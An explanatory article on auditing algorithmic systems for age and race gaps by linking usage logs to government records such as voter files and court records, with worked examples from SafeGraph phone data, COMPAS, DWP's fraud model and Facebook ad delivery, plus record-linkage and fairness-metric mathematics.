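# Using linked government records to measure how an AI system's quality differs by age and race

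## Why would an auditor join a usage log to government records?

A bias audit of a deployed AI system compares how well the system works for different groups of people, such as older and younger users or Black and white users. For each case, the auditor needs to know what the system did, which group the person belongs to and what the right answer was. A deployed system normally keeps a usage log, a record of its inputs, outputs and users, but many logs don't include the person's group or the right answer. An auditor can try to get these from administrative records, the data that public bodies keep to do their work, such as voter rolls, court files, social security files and population registers.

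Phone location data are a clear case. SafeGraph, an American company, gathered signals from about 47 million mobile devices and turned them into hourly visit counts for more than six million shops, schools, parks and other places. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the counts to study social distancing, and cities including Los Angeles and San Francisco relied on them to make policy. Each count is in effect a prediction of how busy a place was, but the data include neither the true number of visitors nor their age or race. *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (Coston, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses election day, when a public body had counted the visitors to polling places. It matches polling places in North Carolina to SafeGraph's list of places and takes each voter's age, race and turnout from the voter file.

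### The two missing quantities

SafeGraph's data lacked both demographic labels and the true outcomes needed to check its accuracy. Data from other systems lacks only one of these, so an auditor chooses government records that supply the missing one.

The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has outcome measures but few demographic labels. Its machine-learning classifier, described in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, rates the fraud risk of requests for advance benefit payments before any money goes out. DWP's fairness assessment of the model counts 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024 to 2025. Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that the department had found bias by age but could not test for race or gender "because of the design of the data systems", according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. Computer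 Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports the department's response that it has no immediate concerns of unfair treatment, partly because a human makes every decision. But the human decides after the model has picked whom to refer, so this safeguard doesn't show whether the model refers honest claimants of one race more often than another.

The news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of COMPAS scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The sheriff's office also classified defendants by race, but the scores did not show what defendants did afterwards. To find out, the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth, as ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS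 Recidivism Algorithm* explains.

A voter roll often supplies only the demographic label. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) took self-reported race from North Carolina's voter data and car insurance premiums from elsewhere. An auditor of a lender could also get race from a voter roll, but would need another source for who repaid a loan. Coston and colleagues got both the demographic label and the event they were auditing from one file only because that event, a visit to a polling place, is one that election officials record.

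### Coverage, selection rate and accuracy

A performance gap is the difference between two groups on a stated measure of how well a system works. The measure has to be stated because different measures can give very different gaps from the same file. The figures below come from ProPublica's counts for defendants with at least two years of follow-up. A medium or high score counts as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference (points) |
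|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 | |
| New arrest within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% | 12.1 |
| Flagged as higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% | 24.0 |
| False positive rate: flagged, among those with no new arrest | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21.4 |
| False negative rate: not flagged, among those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% | −19.7 |
| New arrest, among those flagged | 63.0% | 59.1% | 3.8 |

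The selection rate is how often a system flags people in a group, here 58.8% of Black defendants and 34.8% of white defendants. In the notation of *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019), it is P(Ŷ = 1 | A), where A is the group and Ŷ is the system's decision. The formula does not include the true outcome, Y, so an auditor who has group labels but no outcomes can compute it, but it does not measure quality. Even a perfect predictor of new arrests would have flagged 51.4% of the Black defendants and 39.4% of the white defendants, a difference of 12 points.

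Accuracy does measure quality, and measuring it requires Y. It can be measured by error rates or by calibration. An error rate is how often the system was wrong among people with the same true outcome. Among people with no new arrest, for example, COMPAS flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white ones. A calibration check compares how often the predicted outcome occurred among people in different groups who had the same score. The last row of the table is a coarse version of that check, with only two score levels, and it shows a difference of less than four points between the groups.

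Neither result is a mistake. Write p for the share of a group with a new arrest, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people with a new arrest, and FNR for the false negative rate. It then follows from the definitions that

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If p differs between two groups, at least one of an imperfect system's three rates must differ too. An auditor who picks the measure after seeing the results can use the same data to report that the groups are nearly equal or that one group's rate is nearly twice the other's.

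Coverage is the share of real people or events that a dataset captures. Coston and colleagues calculate it for each place by dividing the number of visits in the phone data by the true number, so a polling place with 200 voters and 10 extra devices on election day has a coverage of 5%. Coverage measures the quality of a system that only counts, but not of one that makes decisions about people. A fraud model could score every claimant in the country and still wrongly flag one group at twice the rate of another.

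None of these measures explains why a gap exists. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out that such audits compare groups without holding other features constant, so the size of a gap depends on the population tested. A gap found among Broward County defendants, for example, could be larger or smaller in another population.

The true outcome in these audits is also only a stand-in. ProPublica set out to measure reoffending but measured new arrests, which leave out every crime that led to none. Such a record is quasi-ground truth, meaning that the auditor treats it as the true value although it contains errors. A worse problem sometimes arises when the record accurately measures the wrong thing. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the best-known case, an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for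 extra care. The algorithm predicted future health costs. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker at the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit that treated billing records as the truth would probably have passed the algorithm, because it predicted costs competently.

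### Asking people, or guessing from their names

If only the demographic label is missing, an auditor has two other ways to get it.

One way to learn users' race is to ask them. Their answers require no matching or guesswork, and researchers usually check other sources of race data against self-reports. But few people answer, and those who do are not a random sample. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that the professional network LinkedIn has self-reported race for only about 6% of its US members. They tried to correct statistically for who had chosen to respond. The corrected estimates got the direction of the bias right but were unreliable about its size.

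Even people who do report their race may report it late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) followed 5.3 million American primary care patients whose race was eventually recorded. Race was recorded after a delay for more than 73% of them, and these patients were older and less healthy than the rest. The study then recalculated health gaps for the first quarter of 2018 using only the race data available at the time, which covered 59% of the patients. In Arkansas, the early data showed virtually no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients. With the nearly complete race data available three years later, the difference for the same patients and diagnoses was more than five percentage points.

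The other way, which LinkedIn chose, is to infer race from surname and home area using census tables. This works for nearly every American user, because it requires only a name and an address, not a reply. But the auditor never observes race and outcome for the same person. Suppose 100 loan applicants share a surname and a postcode, the census tables split such people evenly between two groups, and the lender approves 50. The auditor's two files would be identical whether all 50 approvals went to one group or 25 went to each. Kallus and colleagues prove that data of this kind cannot determine the exact size of a gap without unrealistically strong conditions. Xin and colleagues add that inferred race can shrink or inflate a measured gap even when most guesses are right, because the wrong guesses cluster in particular kinds of neighbourhood and so are correlated with the prices under study.

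Record linkage means deciding which entries in two datasets refer to the same person or place. Linking a usage log to government records can give an auditor both demographic data and true outcomes. SafeGraph's data lacked both, and a survey about race or a guess from names would not have supplied the outcomes. Linkage also covers people who would never fill in a company's survey. However, it misses anyone who is absent from the records or whose entry the auditor fails to match, and its results depend on how accurate the matches are.

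### What a linked audit has to get right

The records must be accurate enough, and about equally accurate for each group. A Census Bureau presentation on the quality of US voter registration data (2026) lists two kinds of error, "deadwood" entries for people who have died or whose details are out of date, and wrong demographic labels. If two groups are the same size and a random 10% of each is labeled as the other, every measured gap shrinks to 80% of its real size, so a 20-point gap appears as 16 points. If the wrong labels are not random, they can make the measured gap larger or smaller.

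Whether a person's usage log is linked to the right government record must not depend on how well the system served that person. In a random sample of 400 cases, ProPublica found that 3.75% (plus or minus 1.8 percentage points) had the wrong criminal record attached because somebody had entered a name or birth date incorrectly. Such errors do limited harm if they are unrelated to the score being audited. But suppose a telephone service uses speech recognition to transcribe callers' names. The names it mishears would be misspelled and have no match in a voter roll, so the audit would miss the system's worst failures, and would miss more of them from the group it serves worst.

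This is a form of selection bias, in which the people or places in the study differ from those left out in a way that affects the result. It is a narrower problem than unrepresentativeness. Voters are older and whiter than the general population, but Coston and colleagues argue that this alone does not invalidate their audit. The audit would fail if, for instance, older voters used smartphones less than older non-voters, or if older voters left their phones at home on election day but carried them otherwise. They think such patterns are unlikely, but checking would require another dataset that includes non-voters.

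Time windows can also introduce selection. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, a 2019 reanalysis, found that the reporters had applied a two-year cutoff to defendants who did not reoffend but not to those who did, which left over 40% too many reoffenders in the two-year file. This inflates the new-arrest rates in the table above, as well as the last row. The false positive rates are less affected because they include only people with no new arrest.

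Finally, the way the auditor builds the estimates must not add a factor that affects both measured demographics and measured quality, a condition Coston and colleagues call "no induced confounding". Their example concerns where people vote. Suppose the phone data capture 10% of people of every age. Younger voters go to a community centre, where 100 people vote and 400 others come for classes and meetings. Older voters go to a fire station, where 100 people vote and nobody else visits. The phone data show 50 devices at the centre and 10 at the station. Dividing devices by voters gives coverage of 50% at the younger voters' site and 10% at the older voters' site, even though the phone data capture both age groups at the same rate.

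An auditor has to remove a difference of that sort, but not every difference with an outside cause. Rural areas may have both older residents and poor phone reception, which would lower coverage at the places older people visit even if age had no effect on phone use. Some of their visits would still be missing from the data, and a city that puts testing sites at the busiest places on the list would overlook places they go.

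## How is a usage log joined to a government record?

The method depends on what the log and the government record have in common. If both contain the same identity number, an auditor can match people on it. If not, the auditor can compare names, birth dates and addresses to work out which entries probably belong to the same person. Some logs record places rather than people, so the auditor matches each place to the people a public body recorded there. An outsider who can't see the log can instead upload a list of people of known race to a platform and observe what the system does.

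### Matching people by identity number

Linkage is simple when the log and the government file share an identity number. For each number in the log, the auditor finds the matching government record and copies over the person's age, race or outcome. The result has one row per person, with the system's decision next to the facts needed to check it. The auditor can then calculate selection rates, error rates and calibration for each group, including smaller groups such as older Black women.

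*Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015) describes deterministic linkage, in which two records match if their identifying numbers agree and don't match if they differ. One mistyped digit therefore causes a missed match, or a false match if the wrong number belongs to someone else. Some numbers, including those of patients in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), have a built-in arithmetic check that exposes invalid entries, but the check can't help when the number is blank.

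A bigger limitation is that few systems collect such a number. A tax office or lender usually has one for each taxpayer or customer, but a search engine company has no reason to ask for one. Even when the number is in both files, the law may allow only a statistics office to join them.

### Matching people by name, birth date and address

Names and birth dates are much easier to get. ProPublica's reporters used them to join COMPAS scores to court records, and Ross and co-authors showed that data brokers could combine public Facebook profiles with voter registration records to profile a city's residents. The auditor gets the same kind of file as before, with one row per person, but some rows are missing and some describe the wrong person.

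Exact comparison works badly on names. In a small demonstration by Sayers and colleagues, two files describe the same four people, but only one person's first and last names are identical in both. The other three people's names differ because of nicknames, hyphens, capital letters and typing errors. Auditors can remove some of these differences by cleaning the files first. They can also score how similar two names are and treat any score above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5, as agreement. "Steele" and "Steel" differ by one letter out of six, so their similarity is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

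That still leaves pairs of entries that agree on some fields and not on others. The usual way to weigh them is a model published by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter in 1969 and used by national statistical agencies, according to *Bayesian Record Linkage with Application to Chinese Immigrants in Raleigh-Durham (ChIRDU) Study* (2023). The model needs two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both entries belong to the same person. It falls below 100% because people move, marry and make typing errors. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the entries belong to different people.

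If a field agrees, the odds that the two entries are a match rise by a factor of m/u. If it differs, the odds are multiplied by (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is normally well below 1. The figures here are invented but plausible.

| Field | Agrees for the same person (m) | Agrees for different people (u) | Factor if it agrees | Factor if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 0.05 |
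| Birth date | 98% | 0.005% | 19,600 | 0.02 |
| Postcode | 85% | 0.05% | 1,700 | 0.15 |

Suppose an auditor is looking for one app user in a voter roll of about 5 million people. Before the auditor compares any fields, the odds that a given entry is the right one are 1 to 5 million. If all three fields agree, their factors multiply to about 31.7 billion. Dividing that by 5 million gives odds of about 6,300 to 1, or a match probability of 99.98%.

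Now suppose that only the postcode differs, as it would for someone who has moved. The factors multiply to about 2.8 million, which gives odds of 0.56 to 1 and a match probability of 36%, so the pair is more likely to be a coincidence than a match. Among 5 million strangers, an average of 0.25 would share the user's surname and birth date by chance. The chance that the user's own entry agrees on those two fields but not on the postcode is lower, at 0.14.

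The match probability depends on how common the surname is. For the same pair, it is 98% if only one person in 100,000 has the surname and 5% if one person in 100 has it. Linkage software can account for this by using a separate value of u for each surname.

The auditor also has to estimate m and u. Sayers and colleagues describe a study in which researchers first linked some patients by hospital or NHS number, treated those links as correct, and counted how often the other fields disagreed. If year of birth disagreed for 5% of them, m for that field would be 95%. When no such subset exists, researchers usually estimate the values from the unlinked files with expectation-maximisation, as *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) explains. This procedure alternates between estimating which pairs match and recalculating m and u from those estimates.

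### The independence assumption

Multiplying the factors is valid only if agreement on one field doesn't make agreement on another more or less likely, both among pairs of entries that belong to the same person and among pairs that don't.

Real fields often break this rule, and Sayers and colleagues give postcode and street name as an example. Suppose an auditor adds street name to the comparison, with an m of 90% and a u of 0.05%. Agreement on street name would then raise the odds of a match by a factor of 1,800. But if one in ten strangers who share a postcode also share a street, agreement should raise the odds by a factor of only 9 once the postcode agrees, so the model greatly overstates them. The problem is worse for twins, who share a birth date, usually a surname and often a postcode. The model can give the wrong twin a match probability of 99.98%. Among true matches, someone who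 marries may change surname and address together, so both fields disagree more often than the model predicts.

How much this matters depends on how well the fields tell people apart. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) describes a comparison on hand-checked pairs of records. A model that allowed for dependence was more accurate than the standard one when the fields told people apart poorly, but the two did about equally well when the fields were good at it. The standard model is therefore fairly safe for a log with full names and birth dates, but not for one with only first names and towns.

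### Where to set the cut-off

After scoring the pairs, the auditor has to decide how high a probability counts as a match. Take a log of 10,000 users who are all on the roll of 5 million. With the values above, the model predicts roughly these numbers of pairs:

| Fields that agree | Match probability | True pairs | False pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.98% | 7,910 | 1 |
| Surname and birth date | 36% | 1,400 | 2,500 |
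| Birth date and postcode | 25% | 420 | 1,250 |
| Surname and postcode | 0.6% | 160 | 25,000 |

A cut-off of 90% gives almost no false matches but misses about 2,090 users, or 21%. Lowering it to 30% recovers 1,400 of them but adds 2,500 false matches. Most of the users whose inclusion depends on the cut-off are people who have moved, so the cut-off also affects who is in the audit.

The trade-off is less severe if each user can be linked to only one record. The original model scores every pair separately and often links one entry to several others, as *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) points out. In about four in five of the 2,500 false pairs, the user's own entry agrees on all three fields, so keeping only the best record for each user would remove those pairs and leave about 520. This doesn't help with someone who never registered to vote, because they have no entry of their own to outscore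 the false one. In this example, such a person has about a 22% chance of sharing a surname and birth date with somebody who did register.

Fellegi and Sunter set two cut-offs. Pairs above the upper one are links, pairs below the lower one are not, and a clerk examines those in between. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016), they proved that this rule sends the clerk as few pairs as possible for any chosen rates of false and missed matches. An auditor still has to choose those rates. *Analysis of Linked Files* describes the choice of cut-offs in practice as subjective, with researchers inspecting pairs by hand or comparing quality measures at different values.

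### Matching places

Some logs, such as SafeGraph's phone data, contain locations but no identities. An auditor using such a log knows the mix of people at each place, but not which of them the system served well.

This limits what the design can estimate. Suppose a delivery company's routing software makes 8% of deliveries late in a district where 20% of customers are over 65, and 12% late in a district where 60% are. If each age group has the same late rate in both districts, that rate must be 16% for customers over 65 and 6% for younger ones. But the district rates would also be 8% and 12% if age made no difference within either district and the second had more late deliveries for another reason, perhaps worse roads.

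Place-level data can show that a system works worse in places with more older people, but to conclude that it works worse for older people themselves, the auditor needs an assumption about what happens within each place. Adding more places makes the pattern across them clearer but doesn't remove the need for that assumption.

### Uploading people of known race

Social media companies rarely give outsiders their usage logs, but they let advertisers upload lists of people. On Facebook, an advertiser can supply names, addresses and phone numbers, and the company shows the ad only to the matching accounts. It then reports viewers' age, gender and location, but not their race.

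In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) inferred race from Facebook's reports of where people saw an ad. They took self-reported race from North Carolina's voter file and divided the state's main media markets, the areas that receive the same television stations, into two sets. One audience contained 400,000 white voters from the Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington markets and 400,000 Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and two other markets. If Facebook reported that someone in Raleigh had seen the ad, that person was almost certainly white. A second audience, made up of different people, took Black voters from the first set of markets and white voters from the second.

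The racial mix of one ad's viewers means little by itself. Facebook did not disclose how many of the uploaded voters it had found. If it found 60% of the Black voters and 50% of the white voters on an evenly split list, an ad shown at random would have an audience that was about 55% Black. Black and white users might also be online at different times, or cost different amounts to reach. Ali and colleagues therefore ran several ads at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, and compared them. An unequal match rate affects all the ads alike, so it can't explain a difference between them.

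The audience for an ad for a list of the year's best albums was 45% white, compared with 80% for country music and 13% for hip-hop. Ads for lumber industry jobs reached audiences that were up to 72% white, and ads for taxi driver jobs reached audiences that were up to 75% Black.

However, the album and job ads all went to one large audience in which all the white voters came from one set of markets and all the Black voters from the other. If people around Raleigh were more interested in lumber jobs than people around Charlotte, that regional difference would look like a racial one. The housing ads are better evidence because the researchers ran each one with both the original and the reversed audience. The Black share of viewers still ranged from 51% to more than 72%, depending on the property advertised.

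Reversing the regions cancels out regional differences in an ad's popularity. Suppose an ad is twice as popular in one region as in another, whatever the viewer's race. If the white voters are in the first region and the Black voters are in the second, it reaches 200 white and 100 Black people. With the regions reversed, it reaches 100 white and 200 Black people. Across both runs, it reaches 300 people of each race.

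Travel and out-of-date addresses are another source of error. About 10% of the ads in the North Carolina tests appeared outside the chosen markets, and the researchers could not assign a race to those viewers. In *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) cut this share to less than 1% by using two whole states, Florida and North Carolina, that are at least five hours apart by car. They ran ads that were identical except for the photograph. The audience was 73.8% Black for ads showing Black people and 56.3% Black for ads showing white people. Because both figures are above half even though the uploaded lists were evenly split, only the 17.5-point difference between them is informative.

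These tests contributed to a US Department of Justice lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's owner. Under a 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to bring the race and gender mix of people who see a housing ad closer to the mix of those eligible to see it. Meta later extended the system it used for this to job and credit ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that the system reduced the differences, but that advertisers paid more for each person reached.

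The settlement did not cover education. Between April 2023 and April 2024, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, paired ads for three for-profit colleges, whose students were disproportionately Black, with ads for three public universities. Each audience held 15,000 Black and 15,000 white North Carolina voters. Their measure is the difference D between the Black share of one ad's viewers, s₁, and that of the other's, s₂. To test whether D could be due to chance, they calculated

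Z = D / √(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who saw each ad and s is the Black share of all viewers combined. A Z above 1.64 counts as significant. With 1,500 viewers for each ad and s near one half, D has to be about three points. They tested every pair with both an original and a reversed audience. The for-profit college's ad had the larger Black share in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five. These ads used neutral pictures of campuses or logos. When the researchers switched to pictures from the colleges' own advertising, the differences grew, in one case from 7 points to 11.

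### Testing how Facebook finds similar people

Researchers have also used voter records to test how Facebook chooses an audience. Its Lookalike Audiences tool takes an advertiser's list of people and finds other users who resemble them. After a separate lawsuit, Facebook agreed in 2019 to offer a version for housing, job and credit ads, called Special Ad Audiences, that ignores age, gender, postcode and several other characteristics. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the change made the audiences less skewed.

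For gender, they uploaded lists of 10,000 New York voters with different proportions of men and women, and ran the same ad to each tool's audiences. Facebook reports viewers' gender, so they needed the voter file only to build the lists. When the list was all women, the ad reached an audience that was 96.1% women with the original tool and 91.2% women with the modified tool. Removing gender from the inputs made little difference, presumably because other information about users is closely related to gender.

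Measuring race took more work. The researchers gave each tool a list of 10,000 white or 10,000 Black voters from North Carolina. They also uploaded separate lists of 900,000 white and 900,000 Black voters to see how many of them the new audiences contained. Facebook won't reveal who is in an audience, but it estimates how many people an ad could reach in a day and lets advertisers exclude one list from another. In the researchers' worked example, the large list of white voters has a reach of 81,000, and the audience that the tool built from white voters has a reach of 397,000. Excluding the large list from that audience lowers its reach to 360,000. The 37,000 people removed must be in both, so the audience contains about 46% of the white voters on the large list whom Facebook could reach.

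Repeating this for both races and both tools gave the following results.

| Race of the 10,000 voters supplied | Tool | Share of reachable Black voters included | Share of reachable white voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In these figures, the modified tool is no less skewed than the original. When Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the test with 20 new samples of each race, the modified tool was slightly less skewed than the original, but the racial difference remained.

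The evidence on race is weaker than the evidence on gender. Most people in the new audiences were not on the North Carolina lists, so their race is unknown. The example also depends on the 81,000 people who were reachable out of 900,000 uploaded. Facebook gives its estimates as wide ranges, such as 12,100 to 20,400. The researchers used the lower end throughout, though they found similar results with the middle and upper values.

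### Who sees an ad, and who should

These Facebook audits measure who is shown an ad or is eligible to see it. They don't measure accuracy, because no public record lists who should have seen an ad for a lumber job. Ali and colleagues call their results "skew" and don't claim that all skew is wrong, but they warn that it may be illegal in housing and job ads.

The audits can't fully measure the selection rate either, because Facebook doesn't disclose how many Black and white voters it found. They can compare two ads, because those unknown numbers cancel out. In one of the education tests, 52% of the people who saw an ad for DeVry University were Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State University, so the ratio of Black to white viewers was about 1.4 times as high for DeVry.

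The design also depends on voter files that record race. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) points out that only a few US states publish these. The design is also expensive for anyone running a real campaign. When Corpus and Koenecke helped a state agency check whether its Google ads were reaching women (*Into the Unknown*, 2026), they relied on Google's guesses about users' gender. Google had no guess for some users, and an advertiser that targeted only users labelled male or female would have excluded them.

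## Can voter rolls show whom phone location data misses?

Voter rolls can show which places the phone data undercount and what kinds of people go there. Coston and colleagues compared SafeGraph's phone counts at polling places with turnout in North Carolina's November 2018 general election. SafeGraph recorded fewer phones per voter at polling places with more voters over 65, and at those with more non-white voters. These differences between polling places don't prove that the data miss older or non-white people themselves, and they come from one day in one state.

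Few other events would have allowed the comparison, because it needs a true count of visitors as well as their age and race. Stadiums, for example, count their crowds but don't record spectators' race, and fans gathering outside would distort the phone count. Election officials record who voted, and voters give their date of birth and often their race when they register. North Carolina also separates people who voted in person on election day from those who voted early or by mail, so its records show how many people went to each polling place that day.

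### Matching polling places to SafeGraph's list

The researchers got the voter file from L2, a company that compiles public voter records and estimates a voter's race where the voter hasn't given it. The file lists each voter's precinct, or voting district, but not the building where the precinct votes. The researchers took the building from a state list and then used SafeGraph's matching service to look for it among that company's six million places, losing some polling places at every step.

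| Step | Polling places remaining |
|---|---|
| Find a match with SafeGraph's service | 77.6% |
| Drop matches whose street addresses differ too much | 47.7% |
| Drop polling places with more than one possible match | 42.4% |
| Drop precincts whose names don't agree between files | 30.1% |
| Drop schools | 20.8% |

The initial match rate of 77.6% was misleading because SafeGraph, which doesn't disclose how its service works, sometimes paired a polling place with a neighbouring building or with one at another address. The researchers removed pairs whose addresses differed by three or more words or numbers, which eliminated nearly four in ten of the matches. Some later matches failed for trivial reasons, such as a precinct being listed as "0003" in one file and "3" in the other. The researchers resolved some of these by hand and dropped the rest.

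This left 558 polling places with 539,607 voters, about a third of the 1,581,937 in the full file. Of these voters, 25% were over 65 and 20% were Black, close to the 26% and 19% among all voters. But their polling places were larger. The study's figures imply an average of 967 voters at each place it kept and about 490 at each place it dropped. If SafeGraph covers small polling places differently, the audit wouldn't show it.

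### Subtracting everyone who didn't come to vote

Polling places are often community centres, churches and fire stations, and some of their visitors on election day have come for other reasons. Coston and colleagues therefore calculate coverage as

coverage = (S − Z) / V,

where S is the number of phones that SafeGraph counted at the place on election day and V is the number of people who voted there. Z is an estimate of how many phones would have been there anyway. The election was on a Tuesday, and Z is the average of the counts on the Monday before and the Wednesday after.

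The earlier example of the community centre and fire station shows what the subtraction does. The phone data capture 10% of everyone, younger people vote at the centre, and older people vote at the station.

| | Community centre | Fire station |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 100 | 100 |
| Other visitors each day | 400 | 0 |
| Phones on election day (S) | 50 | 10 |
| Average phones on the days either side (Z) | 40 | 0 |
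| Coverage without subtraction (S / V) | 50% | 10% |
| Coverage with subtraction | 10% | 10% |

The subtraction removes the induced confounding, so coverage comes out equal. It also removes any steady traffic from a busy shop next door that SafeGraph wrongly credits to the polling place.

The method works only if the number of phones at the centre on Monday and Wednesday is close to what it would have been on Tuesday without the election. If the centre cancelled its classes to make room for the polls, SafeGraph might count 10 phones on election day and 40 on the days either side, giving a coverage of −30%.

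The researchers got negative estimates like this at schools, where holidays and sports events make traffic hard to predict. A place's count changed by more than 100 from one day to the next in 169 cases, all at schools. When the researchers tested how well neighbouring days predict an ordinary day, the typical error was about 15 visits at schools and 5 elsewhere. They therefore dropped schools.

Even an error of 5 phones is large here. The study's regression results imply that coverage at a polling place with a typical mix of voters was only about 1.6%. At a place with 967 voters, that is about 15 extra phones, so an error of 5 in the background would change the estimate by a third. Such errors mostly add noise. They would create a false gap only if they tended to go in opposite directions at places with older and younger voters. Two alternative ways of estimating the background changed the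 main correlations by no more than 0.01, so the choice of neighbouring days made little difference.

### Coverage by age and race

Before comparing groups, Coston and colleagues checked whether polling places with more voters also had more extra phones. They ranked the places by each count and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.383, so busier places tended to have more phones, but the phone count was a poor guide to turnout at any single place. Places with 20 extra phones had anywhere from about 300 to 2,300 voters.

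The rank correlation between coverage and the share of voters over 65 was −0.14, and between coverage and the share of non-white voters it was −0.11. Both correlations are weak but statistically significant.

In a regression, coverage was 0.35 points lower for each additional 10 percentage points in the share of voters over 65, a drop equal to about a fifth of typical coverage. It was 0.12 points lower for each additional 10 points in the share of non-white voters. Age and race together accounted for only about 4% of the variation in coverage between places.

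Measuring differences by age or race alone understates them. Non-white voters in North Carolina are younger on average, so places with many older voters tend to be whiter, and the two effects partly cancel out. Once the researchers accounted for race, the estimated effect of age grew by a quarter. Coverage was lowest at places whose voters were both older and less white. The regression term for this combination was close to zero, so there was no clear sign that it was worse than the sum of the two effects.

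These differences could still affect policy, for example if a health agency handed out masks in proportion to phone traffic. Coston and colleagues split the polling places at the median share of older voters and at the median share of non-white voters, then compared each group's share of the phones with its share of the voters.

| Polling places | Share by phone traffic | Share by actual voters | Difference |
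|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, whiter | 33% | 25% | +33% |
| Younger, less white | 33% | 35% | −5% |
| Older, whiter | 19% | 18% | +9% |
| Older, less white | 13% | 21% | −37% |

The loss falls almost entirely on places that are both older and less white. Older, whiter places would get roughly what they should.

Stanford HAI's *Finding the COVID-19 Victims that Big Data Misses* (2021), a news article from the university's AI institute, reports that traffic at places with younger, largely white visitors is more than four times as likely to appear in the data as traffic at places with older, non-white visitors. The allocation figures imply a smaller ratio of about two. The article may be comparing more extreme groups of places, since splitting at the median puts many places near the middle in each group.

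The researchers also considered a city that puts mobile testing sites at the busiest places. SafeGraph's data could rank a place with 10 percentage points more voters over 65 than another nearly 50 positions too low out of 558. The effect of race was smaller, at about seven positions for every 10 points.

### What the placebo test can detect

A placebo test repeats an analysis where no effect should exist, which shows how large a result can arise without one. Coston and colleagues repeated theirs on 40 other weekdays in October and November 2018. For each polling place, they took the day's count, subtracted the average count on the neighbouring days, and divided the difference by the number of people who had voted there on election day. They then correlated the result with those voters' age or race. Nobody was voting there on the other days, so any correlation had to come from ordinary traffic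 or chance.

The test addresses time-invariant confounding, in which something related to voters' demographics affects traffic both on election day and on other days. If traffic at places used by older voters followed a pattern that the subtraction didn't properly correct for, negative correlations should also have appeared on ordinary weekdays.

The p-value is the share of the 41 days, including election day, on which the correlation was at least as negative as on election day. For both age and race, the correlation was most negative on election day, so the p-value was 1/41, or about 0.024. This is the smallest value the test can give, and it doesn't measure how much more negative the correlation was on election day than on the other days.

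When the researchers analysed age and race together, the p-value for age was again 1/41. For race it was 2/41, or 0.049, because one ordinary weekday showed a race effect at least as strong as election day's. A second such day would have raised the p-value to 0.073, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The 40 days are also less informative than 40 independent trials. Each day's figure uses counts from the days before and after it, so one odd day affects three results. Only eight of the days were Tuesdays. If a community centre holds its busiest classes on Tuesdays, those eight are the relevant comparison, and with nine Tuesdays in total, the smallest possible p-value is 0.11.

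More seriously, the test can miss any fault that removes a fixed share of visits. After the subtraction, the count on an ordinary day is close to zero everywhere, so such a fault barely changes it. Suppose two polling places each have 1,000 voters, 20 of whom carry a phone that SafeGraph tracks. Each place also has 40 tracked phones from other visitors every day. At the place with older voters, SafeGraph has drawn the building's outline badly, so it detects only half the phones inside.

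| | Correct outline, younger voters | Bad outline, older voters |
|---|---|---|
| Phones counted on an ordinary day | 40 | 20 |
| Extra phones on an ordinary day | 0 | 0 |
| Phones counted on election day | 60 | 30 |
| Extra phones on election day | 20 | 10 |
| Coverage on election day | 2% | 1% |

The placebo test detects no problem because the two polling places don't differ on ordinary days. But on election day, coverage is twice as high at one as at the other, even though voters at both were equally likely to carry a tracked phone.

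Whether this would be a false result depends on the question. If the outline is wrong all year, SafeGraph does undercount that place, and Coston and colleagues would count that as unequal coverage. But the fix would be to redraw the outline, and the gap would not be evidence of how older people use phones.

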